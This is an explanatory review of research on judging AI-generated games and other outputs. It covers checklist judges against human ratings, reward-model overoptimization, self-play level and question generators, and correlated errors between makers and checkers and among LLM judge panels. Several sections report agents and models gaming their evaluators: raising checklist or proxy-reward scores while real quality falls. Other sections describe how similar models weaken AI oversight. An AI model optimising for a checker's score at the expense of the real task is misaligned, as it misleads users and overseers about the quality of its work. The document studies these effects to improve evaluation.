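Among games that scored 80 or more on the checklist, a higher score barely predicted whether people would rate a game better. Both negative figures could be due to chance, so they don't show that people disliked games with very high scores.

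The choice of measure also affected which model scored higher. On the 30 tasks the researchers classed as easy, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 86.8 on the checklist and GPT-6 Astra averaged 82.0, but people preferred GPT-6 Astra's games by 46.6 to 40.9. The same reversal happened on the 40 medium tasks. The judge ran on GPT-6 Astra, so favouritism towards its own model can't explain Claude's higher checklist scores.

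A game could do well on the checklist and still be unpleasant to play. For example, a racing game with its left and right keys swapped could get full marks for responsive keys. One version of a game based on *Need for Speed Unbound* had this fault until the model revised it in response to players' comments.

### Why 0.89 and 0.174 can both be right

PlaytestArena's rank correlation of 0.89 and *AAAWorld*'s 0.174 measure different things. In PlaytestArena, the judge and the people answered the same questions, which experts had written for that particular game. In *AAAWorld*, the judge counted working functions while people rated quality. The low correlation shows that this count is a poor proxy for quality, but the agent may still have filled in all 41 items correctly.

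The correlation between a judge's rankings and people's rankings also depends on how widely the games vary in quality. Suppose a judge and a group of people each rank ten games, five broken and five working. Both put all the broken games below all the working ones, but their orders within each group of five are unrelated. In the formula for Spearman's correlation, each group then adds 20 to the sum of squared rank differences, for a total of 40. The correlation across all ten games is 1 − 6 × 40/(10 × 99), or about 0.76, but the correlation across the five working games is zero.

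*AAAWorld*'s figure excludes the 31 versions that failed the basic tests, and nearly three-quarters of the rest scored at least 80 on the checklist. This leaves few obviously broken games to raise the correlation. Huang and colleagues don't report which system made the games their annotators played, so it's unclear how much a wider range of quality contributed to their figure of 0.89.

Finally, the two studies measured human judgment differently. PlaytestArena's annotators marked each game pass or fail on several specific points, and its score was the share of points it passed. *AAAWorld*'s raters gave an overall impression, on which people disagree much more. The average of about 12 ratings had a reliability of 0.727, where 1 means that another group of raters would give exactly the same averages. By a standard formula, this implies a correlation of only about 0.18 between two individual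 raters.

Noisy ratings lower the correlation, but they explain little of the gap. If the human averages were perfectly reliable, the correlation would be 0.20 by a rough estimate (0.174 divided by the square root of 0.727), which is still very low.

### Training a reviewer on human ratings

Instead of relying on a checklist, a model could learn directly from human ratings. *AAAWorld* trained a version of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, on games based on 205 commercial titles and tested it on games based on 25 other titles. For each game, the model received 16 frames from a recording of a person playing and predicted the typical human score, adjusted for harsh and lenient raters.

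| Reviewer | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, untrained | 30.5 points | 0.380 |
| GPT-6 Astra, untrained | 24.8 points | 0.381 |
| Qwen3.5, trained | 7.5 points | 0.383 |

Training reduced the average error by about three-quarters but barely improved the model's ability to rank games by human preference. The model had mainly learned what scores people tend to give. On another 25 games, which the researchers kept for development, the trained model ranked games better than the untrained ones, scoring 0.401 against 0.291 for Qwen3.5 and 0.344 for GPT-6 Astra, but this advantage disappeared on the final test.

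Most generated games got similar scores, so an error of 7.5 points on a 100-point scale is less impressive than it sounds. On 15 tasks that the researchers set aside as a separate challenge, the reported results imply that scores for GPT-6 Astra's first versions had a standard deviation of about 9 to 11 points. With that spread, a program that gave every game the average score would typically be off by 7 to 9 points. Scores in the final test may have varied more because the games came from more models. Even so, much of the improvement could have come from learning the average score.

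A correlation of 0.38 is less disappointing given how much people disagree. The reliability figure implies that one person's ratings would correlate at about 0.36 with the average of a dozen other people's, so all three reviewers ranked games about as well as one more person might. This comparison is rough because the reliability figure covers a different set of games and doesn't include the adjustment for harsh and lenient raters.

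The reviewers did worse when they played the games themselves than when they watched a recording of a person playing. Untrained Qwen3.5's rank correlation fell from 0.380 to 0.218. A smaller model that the researchers trained to both play and score reached 0.322. A person's recording includes sensible choices about where to go and what to try, while a reviewer that plays badly may never see the parts that people liked.

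### What people can judge in 73 seconds

The human ratings in *AAAWorld* are also limited, because the median session had only 73 seconds of active play. That is long enough to notice ugly graphics or awkward controls, but often too short to tell whether a strategy game has interesting decisions or whether its third level can be finished. A game that starts slowly and improves would probably get a low score, while one with nothing after an attractive opening could get a high one. Longer sessions went with slightly higher ratings (a correlation of 0.160), but this doesn't show what the same people would have thought after an hour.

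The raters were also comparing each game with a commercial one, so a strange but original game might score badly because it doesn't resemble the commercial game, even if people enjoy it. The scale therefore measures how close a game comes to the quality of an existing one, which overlaps with fun but isn't the same. Luo, Wang and colleagues state that their own scores measure whether a game delivers what its specification asked for, not whether it is fun.

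## What happens when a generator is optimised against its tester?

The scores the tester gives usually go up. The artifacts often get better too, but by less than their scores, and sometimes they get worse. Random errors in the scores can explain why the artifacts improve less than expected, but not why their quality would fall.

### Why the winner disappoints

The simplest way to optimise against a tester is to make many artifacts and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the artifact's quality plus an error that is independent of quality and averages zero. The winner is probably good, but it probably also got lucky. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an artifact with score s is:

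m + r(s − m), where r = var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

Here m is the average quality, and var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

Suppose a generator's games have an average quality of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the tester's errors also have a standard deviation of 10. Then r is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5, so a game that scores 80 has an expected quality of 65. If a designer keeps only the top-scoring game, the result depends on how many the generator makes:

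| Games made | Expected top score | Expected quality of that game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 |
| 10,000 | 104.5 | 77.2 |

Making more games still improves the top-scoring game, but its score overstates its quality by about 18 points with 100 games and 27 with 10,000. Halving the tester's error would raise the expected quality of the top-scoring game out of 100 from 67.7 to 72.4.

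*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a limit on this overstatement that holds for any distribution of quality. If large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution with variance v, the expected overstatement for the best of K artifacts is at most √(2v ln K), plus any fixed amount by which the tester overrates everything. In the example, the limit is 30 points for 100 games and 43 for 10,000.

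Averaging several judges lowers v, but only to the extent that their errors differ. If J judges have the same error variance σ² and an average error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J). Averaging ten judges with independent errors reduces the variance to 10% of one judge's, but with a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 55%.

Agreement among the judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates dark, moody games by ten points, the scores are the same as if those games were ten points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

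None of this would make the winner worse, on average, than a randomly chosen artifact. As long as errors are independent of quality, a better game is at least as likely as a worse one to get the top score. If optimisation lowers quality, there must be another cause.

### How a higher score can mean lower quality

One possible cause is that the generator neglects whatever the tester doesn't measure. Suppose an agent has ten hours to work on a game, and people care equally about its functions and its feel. Each adds the square root of the hours spent on it to the game's quality, so the first few hours help most. With five hours on each, the total quality is √5 + √5, or about 4.5. If the tester checks only functions, spending nine hours on functions and one on feel would raise the tester's score from 2.2 to 3 but lower the total quality to 4.

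*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" for the stage at which raising the proxy lowers the true reward. The paper treats this as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the idea that optimising a measure makes it a worse measure.

The best-known experiment on this is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained a language model against a reward model, a model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. A second, "gold" reward model stood in for the people. As training went on, the first reward model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

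A later study gives the gold score as d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks when d is about 2.7, returns to its starting level at about 7.4 and then falls below it.

Gao and colleagues found that the constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so they could predict how high the gold score would get, although that score came from a model standing in for people.

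That later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found a similar rise and fall in methods that train no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length, which is a simple feature that a model can exploit, didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

### Revising games from a checklist

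*AAAWorld* tested this on games, with people as the final judges. GPT-6 Astra made games for 15 tasks using each of two harnesses, Codex and OpenCode. It then revised each of the 30 games over three more rounds, in four separate versions of the experiment:

- It got general instructions to add mechanics, test the game and polish it.
- It got the checklist agent's report, with the score and evidence for each item that fell short.
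- It got short critiques from experienced developers.
- It got players' average ratings and a summary of their comments.

People rated the games without knowing the round or the type of feedback. The table shows how scores changed between the first and fourth rounds, averaged over the two harnesses. Both scales run from 0 to 100.

| Feedback | Checklist score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | +2.30 | −0.25 |
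| Checklist report | +3.97 | −3.35 |
| Developers' critiques | +2.51 | +3.21 |
| Players' ratings and comments | +2.93 | +5.06 |

With the checklist report, the checklist score rose by 3.5 points under Codex and 4.5 under OpenCode, while human ratings fell by 3.7 and 3.0. A studio choosing by checklist score alone would have picked the method that people liked least.

The games already averaged about 88 on the checklist at the start, and around that level higher scores barely predict better human ratings. The checklist also leaves out much of what people disliked. Visual quality was the lowest-rated of four qualities in 21 of the 30 original games, but the checklist's graphics items cover things like whether the scene is visible and resizes properly, and none covers whether it looks good.

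The revisions also spoiled things that had worked. People graded each game on stability, playability, visual quality and feedback to the player's actions, which gives 120 grades for the 30 original games. Of these, 88 were B or better and 32 were lower:

| Feedback | Good grades kept (of 88) | Low grades raised to B or better (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 68 | 24 |
| Checklist report | 60 | 7 |
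| Developers' critiques | 82 | 26 |
| Players' ratings and comments | 80 | 29 |

Some low grades would have risen anyway, because a few were low by chance, but that can't explain why the checklist report did so much worse than general instructions. It did worst on playability, where only 9 of 22 good grades stayed good. This fits the idea that the agent put its effort into the checklist at the expense of everything else, although *AAAWorld* doesn't measure where the effort went.

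Human comments could lead to specific improvements. The original version of a rhythm game based on *Thumper* was rated 31.8. After developers' comments, the agent added a tutorial that waits for the player to press a key at the right moment, and the rating rose to 47.3. In a separate revision based on players' comments, it added a timing gauge and a bright ring for successful hits, and the rating rose to 41.4.

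### What the experiment leaves open

GPT-6 Astra both made the games and ran the checklist, so it may have had the same blind spots in both roles. No version of the experiment used a different model as the checker, so we can't tell from the results how much this mattered. A different model or a person filling in the same 41 items might have produced equally unhelpful reports.

The advantage of player feedback is also less certain than the main figures suggest. In the fourth round, games revised with player feedback outscored those revised with the checklist report by 8.9 points under Codex and 7.9 under OpenCode. But 159 of the 420 final ratings in the player-feedback group came from people who had already given feedback on the same task. They may have been pleased to see their own suggestions in the game, even though nobody told them which version they were playing.

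Excluding such people from both groups reduced player feedback's lead to 3.7 points under Codex, less than half its original size, and to 5.0 under OpenCode. For this analysis, *AAAWorld* reports only the gap between the groups, so it isn't clear how much of the checklist group's own decline would remain.

Another reanalysis kept all the raters, adjusted for how harsh each one was and used median scores. The lead was then 7.3 points under Codex and 4.0 under OpenCode, though the OpenCode lead could be due to chance. All these results come from one model and 15 tasks.

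### Feedback from an AI playtester

Huang and colleagues' Play2Code had better results with AI feedback. A game agent writes a game, and a playtesting agent plays it through the screen without seeing the code or the scoring rubric. The playtester then writes a summary and a list of suggested fixes, such as checking what triggers a patrol if the enemies stand still. The game agent decides which suggestions to follow, and the process repeats until the playtester is satisfied or five rounds have passed, with an average of 3.2 rounds.

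A separate agent, PlaytestArena's GPT-5.5 judge, then scores the game. Average scores rose with each round. Across three models, Play2Code's games met 66.8% of the criteria, compared with 52.2% for OpenGame, which builds and runs its games but doesn't play them. On the games made with GPT-5.4, Play2Code led OpenGame by about 17 points with GPT-5.5 as the judge and with each of the two alternative judges.

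The playtester gave useful feedback even though it shared a model with the game agent. Playing the game seems to have mattered more than whether the two shared a model. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own code instead of getting a playtester's report, its score fell from 72.3% to 58.7%.

For 50 games, Huang and colleagues also replaced the playtesting agent with five graduate students, who played the games and, like the agent, wrote their reports without seeing the rubric. The students' feedback led to higher scores than the agent's in every round. The gap was widest in the later rounds, when the students kept finding subtle faults that the agent missed. The researchers chose games on which the agent's feedback had produced moderate gains, so the gap might be different on others.

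Play2Code's games started with more obvious faults than *AAAWorld*'s, so its playtester had more room to help. That playtester also looked for anything wrong with the game, while *AAAWorld*'s checklist agent reported on a fixed list. The two also measured success differently. Play2Code's AI judge found that more of the requested behaviours worked in later versions, but nobody asked people whether they enjoyed those versions more, so a decline like the one in *AAAWorld* could have gone unnoticed.

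### Training a level generator and a player together

A generator can also adapt to a player that is still learning. The player then acts as the tester, and its results determine which levels the generator makes next. If the generator is optimised only to make the player fail, it can build levels that nobody can finish.

POET, from Wang, Lehman and colleagues' *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer* (2019), avoids levels that are too hard or too easy for the player. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. It starts with flat ground and creates new courses by changing features such as gap width, stump height and surface roughness. Each course has its own walker, and POET regularly checks whether a walker from another course would do better.

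A new course in POET must meet a "minimal criterion", which is that its walker scores between 50 and 300 on the course before training there. Among the courses that meet the criterion, POET gives priority to the most unusual. Walkers earn points mainly for moving forward and lose 100 if they fall. A walker has solved a course if it reaches the end with at least 230 points.

This gradual approach produced walkers that could cross courses on which ordinary training failed. Wang and colleagues took three of POET's hardest courses and trained new walkers directly on them, five times per course. The best scores on the three courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles because moving on risked a fall.

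The minimal criterion doesn't guarantee that anyone can finish a course. A walker could score 50 on a course with an impossible gap halfway along. An earlier method required at least one current player to solve each new maze, which does guarantee that the maze can be finished. But it also rejected mazes that a player could have solved after a little more training. POET accepts some unsolvable courses to keep promising ones.

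People also have to choose the limits of 50 and 300, and different games would need different limits. *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (2020) points out that POET can use such limits because the walkers' scores vary continuously. If a game's only scores were win and loss, a narrow defeat would score the same as a hopeless one.

### Using a second player to rule out impossible levels

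Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced the fixed limits with a second player. In their method, PAIRED, one agent builds levels, and both a learner and the second player play them. The builder's reward is the learner's regret, which is the second player's return minus the learner's. A return is the total reward an agent gets from playing, with later rewards usually counting for less.

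| Level | Second agent's return | Learner's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Maze with a long detour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Room with no way out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PAIRED rewards its level builder when a second agent outperforms the learner, so the builder chooses a maze that the second agent can finish and the learner can't. A builder rewarded only for the learner's failure would choose a room with no way out. If agents also get more reward for finishing quickly, PAIRED's builder does best with the easiest level that only the second agent can finish. As the learner improves, the builder has to find harder levels.

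Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on mazes that people had designed. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's learners succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for learners whose builder was trained only to make them fail. On another, the figures were 18% and 0%. Learners trained on random levels never solved either maze.

True regret compares the learner with the best possible player, but PAIRED compares it with a second agent that is still learning. If neither agent can finish a level, PAIRED measures zero regret, whether the level is impossible or just very hard. The builder therefore gets no reward for levels that would expose a weakness the two agents share. Dennis and colleagues prove that the learner minimises its worst-case regret, but their proof assumes conditions that training may never meet. All the agents must be at an equilibrium, where none can do better by changing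 only its own strategy, and the builder and second agent must have jointly found their best response to the learner.

Luck can also raise a level's regret. To reduce noise, PAIRED calculates regret by subtracting the learner's average return from the second agent's best return over several attempts. Suppose a level has two identical doors, with the exit behind one of them at random. Both agents succeed half the time, but the second agent will probably succeed at least once in several attempts. Its best return is then 1 and the learner's average is about 0.5, so the level has a regret of about 0.5 even though there is nothing to learn.

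### Models that set their own questions

Language models can also train on questions that another model writes. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so the Solver answers each question ten times and the system treats its most common answer as correct.

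If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half the answers match. Suppose the Solver answers 12 five times, 15 three times and 10 twice. The Challenger gets the full reward, and the Solver then trains to answer 12, even if the correct answer is 15.

The reward also doesn't distinguish difficult questions from ambiguous ones, because both can split the Solver's answers. The system keeps only questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match. This filter removes some bad questions, but many wrong answers can still pass it.

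The labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. Huang, Yu and colleagues checked the labels of 200 questions from each of three rounds against GPT-4o's answers, and the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. That drop is too large to be due to chance, but GPT-4o may also have made more mistakes on the harder questions, so the true figures are uncertain.

The Solver still improved at first. The 4-billion-parameter version's average score on maths tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 46.5 after a fourth. The 0.6-billion-parameter version peaked after one round. Both ended above their starting scores. The falling label accuracy may have caused the later declines, but the experiment doesn't isolate it from other possible causes.

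VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, had the same problem. Its estimated label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds, according to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026). In that paper's own system, a model describes an image as a list of claims, such as the colour of a mug and its position beside a book. A checker verifies the claims one at a time, and a program uses the description to write questions and calculate the answers.

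Absolute Zero, another self-play system, sets itself coding tasks and checks the answers by running Python, which is more reliable than a majority vote. Even so, R-Zero had higher average maths scores with all four models that Huang, Yu and colleagues tried. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because R-Zero practised maths and Absolute Zero practised coding, but it shows that a model can learn a lot from labels that are often wrong.

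Label accuracy doesn't have to fall. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model starts with some correctly labelled questions and then labels others from a fixed collection, moving on to harder ones. Its labels became more accurate over three rounds. Unlike R-Zero, this system has no Challenger rewarded for finding questions that the Solver answers inconsistently.

All these systems work on questions with a correct answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues say that R-Zero would be hard to extend to creative writing or dialogue, where correctness isn't clearly defined. A majority vote on whether a game is fun would have the same problem.

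## How often do a maker and its checker make the same mistakes?

A maker and its checker make the same mistakes much more often than they would by chance. This happens with programs that people wrote separately and with language models from different companies. Engineers studied this problem decades before language models could write code, because some safety systems relied on separately written programs to compensate for each other's faults.

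### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification without talking to one another. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. Some engineers also saw this as an easy answer to the oracle problem. They would run two versions on many inputs and assume the output was correct wherever the two agreed.

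Both uses rely on the versions rarely failing together. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program takes in radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The team then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests.

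The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

To test whether this could be chance, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail together if they failed independently. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none fails is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). They subtracted this and the chance that exactly one fails from 1, which left the chance of a joint failure. Over a million inputs, that comes to about 126 joint failures, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual number was ten times as high, or 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

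Some pairs failed together far more often than average. One program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, we would expect fewer than one shared failure on those inputs.

Many of the students had made similar mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle at one of the points can be 180 degrees as well as 0. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

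### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the result reflected a casual process. They said the programmers were students, the program was small, and a more disciplined method would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had produced different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether its programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later ran such a test and also rejected independence.

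One objection that matters particularly for a maker and a checker is that two programs can fail on the same input but give different wrong outputs, which would alert anyone comparing them. The original experiment counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, so it could have counted such cases as shared failures. Knight and Leveson replied that they had repeated the voting on each result separately and got the same outcome. Each result is a yes or a no, so two programs that get the same one wrong must give the same wrong answer.

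Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) suggests that this program was an unusually bad case because it contains many steps that combine conditions with "or". If one condition in such a step is wrongly false, the error shows only when all the others are false too. Two programs get the same inputs, so their hidden errors tend to show up together, even if the errors are otherwise unrelated.

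The critics were partly right about process, since Bishop reports that later experiments with tighter controls produced fewer shared faults. Voting among three programs reduced failures about fourfold on average in the NASA experiment and about thirteenfold in a later one. Both gains were useful, but shared faults still limited them.

### Why separate work can fail together

Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input, let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on it. Two versions written separately will then both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is:

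E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E means the average over inputs. The first term on the right is the product of the versions' overall failure rates. The second is the variance in difficulty, which can't be negative. The rate of joint failure is therefore higher than that product unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of all inputs, and multiplying the two failure rates (0.005 × 0.005) gives an estimate of 25 joint failures per million inputs. But on the hard 1%, both versions fail together a quarter of the time, which gives 2,500 joint failures per million inputs. That is 100 times the estimate, even though neither programmer influenced the other.

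Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions written by different methods. If the methods have different difficulties, θ₁ and θ₂, the chance of a joint failure is:

E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods and negative if one method tends to do well where the other does badly. In the example, if a different 1% of inputs were hard for the second method, the two versions would never fail together.

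A checker therefore needs different weaknesses from the maker, and working separately doesn't ensure this. In the two-floor level, players who dropped to the lower floor before fetching the key were softlocked. A generator and a tester that both tend to overlook early drops would accept that level, even if unrelated companies had built them.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Of these programs, 27 never failed in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

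Most of the faulty programs got the same geometry wrong. Two conditions depend on the smallest circle that can contain three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Even among pairs of faulty programs written in different programming languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

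Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, so outvoting that one program accounted for much of the benefit.

That experiment covers a single task, whereas *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, the figure was only 24%. Asking a model to reason step by step or to be unconventional barely changed which tests its programs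 failed.

Groups of programs from a single model still solved more problems than mixed groups, 94% compared with 91%. This is probably because Nogueira and colleagues first discarded programs that failed basic tests. Strong models had more programs left, so they probably supplied more of the single-model groups. Mixing models made failures less alike, but it also brought in weaker programs.

### What a checker misses

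Accuracy and similarity both matter, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates them. Suppose two models judge the same false claims. The first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The share that both accept, which is the rate of false agreement, is:

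p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If the maker accepts 10% of false claims, the checker accepts 5% and ρ is 0.3, the share that both accept is 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.065, or about 2.5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the maker accepts 100, and the checker also accepts about 25 of those. If their errors were independent, the checker would accept only five of them.

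A correlation of 0.3 sounds modest, but here it makes the checker miss about a quarter of the maker's errors instead of a twentieth. The table shows what happens with other checkers:

| Checker's error rate | Correlation with maker | Maker's errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5.0% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 24.6% |
| 2.5% | 0.3 | 16.6% |
| 5% | 0.15 | 14.8% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 23.5% |

Halving a checker's error rate helps about as much as halving the correlation between its errors and the maker's. So a checker with half the correlation but twice the error rate is hardly better than the one it replaces.

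### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Two models that are both wrong about a yes-or-no claim must agree, but when a question has several possible answers, they could be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement would reveal a problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer.

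One study compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a public leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

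Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people fall for the same trick answers too. But whatever the cause, a checker that makes the same mistake as the maker will still accept the wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also tried using one model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks for answering correctly where the judge was wrong.

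Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to real judging in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine judges read answers that 39 models had written in their own words and decided, without an answer key, whether each was correct. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure how similar each judge was to each model. Like Cohen's kappa, their measure corrects for chance agreement, which they calculated from the models' accuracies.

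Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, but on the multiple-choice version Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Across the nine judges, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

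Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. If this continues, checkers will share more of the makers' remaining errors as models improve. But mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the trend. If 2% of a key is wrong, those questions could account for up to 4% of the supposed errors of a model that scores 50%, and up to a fifth for a model that scores 90%. Two accurate models that both answered those questions correctly would be counted as making the same mistakes.

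The trend also doesn't appear in every study. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger coding models failed in more distinctive ways, and that pairs of weak models had the most similar failures. They compared which tests the programs failed, not which wrong answers the programs gave, and used only twelve models, so their findings may not conflict with the trend.

### Nine judges worth about two

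One response to an unreliable judge is to ask several and take a vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had answers from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common answer as correct.

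The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The Kish formula, from survey statistics, converts this into a number of independent votes. With k judges and an average correlation φ, it gives:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

This rearranges the formula for averaging several judges' errors from the discussion of optimisation. The average of nine correlated judges is about as noisy as the average of 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

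The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456.

Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests that judges make the same mistakes because some sentences are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by sorting items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much people disagreed about them. Differences between these levels explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Finer levels explained up to a third of the gap on some datasets. But this test measures only difficulty for people. If people found an item easy and every model found it hard, the models' shared errors on it would count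 as unexplained, even though they fit Eckhardt and Lee's model.

The 2.18 figure also depends on what counts as an error. Many of the items are ambiguous, and when people split 55 to 45 between two answers, it is hard to call the less popular one wrong. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the low figure, though, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. By a rough estimate, ten people answering the full set would be worth 5.8 votes.

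### Choosing a checker from another family

The usual advice is to check one company's model with another's. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. For the main comparison, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

| | Same family | Different families |
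|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Pairing different families clearly reduced the correlation but barely changed false agreement. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

One reason is that about half of the false agreement came from the formula's first term, p₁p₂, which depends only on how often each model is wrong. The correlation affects only the other half. Two of the families also had just one model each. Those models appeared only in cross-family pairs and happened to be less accurate, which cancelled some of the benefit of pairing across families. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement was the same within and across families with one type of probe, and about one percentage point lower across families with the other.

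False agreement varied far more across individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, partly because some sets of claims were harder than others. On average, the second model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes.

Most people don't use probes as judges, and Gorbett and colleagues don't report the family comparison for the models' written verdicts. But the studies of ordinary answers point the same way. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same company had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer more than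 99% of the time.

### Work without an answer key

These studies of judges and shared answers mostly use fixed claims or questions, where it is clear when two models are both wrong. A judge of a game or an essay assesses something another model made, often with no agreed answer. Gorbett and colleagues say errors may be more correlated in that setting. A checker that reads the maker's work might repeat its mistakes, for example when a model writes tests after seeing faulty code.

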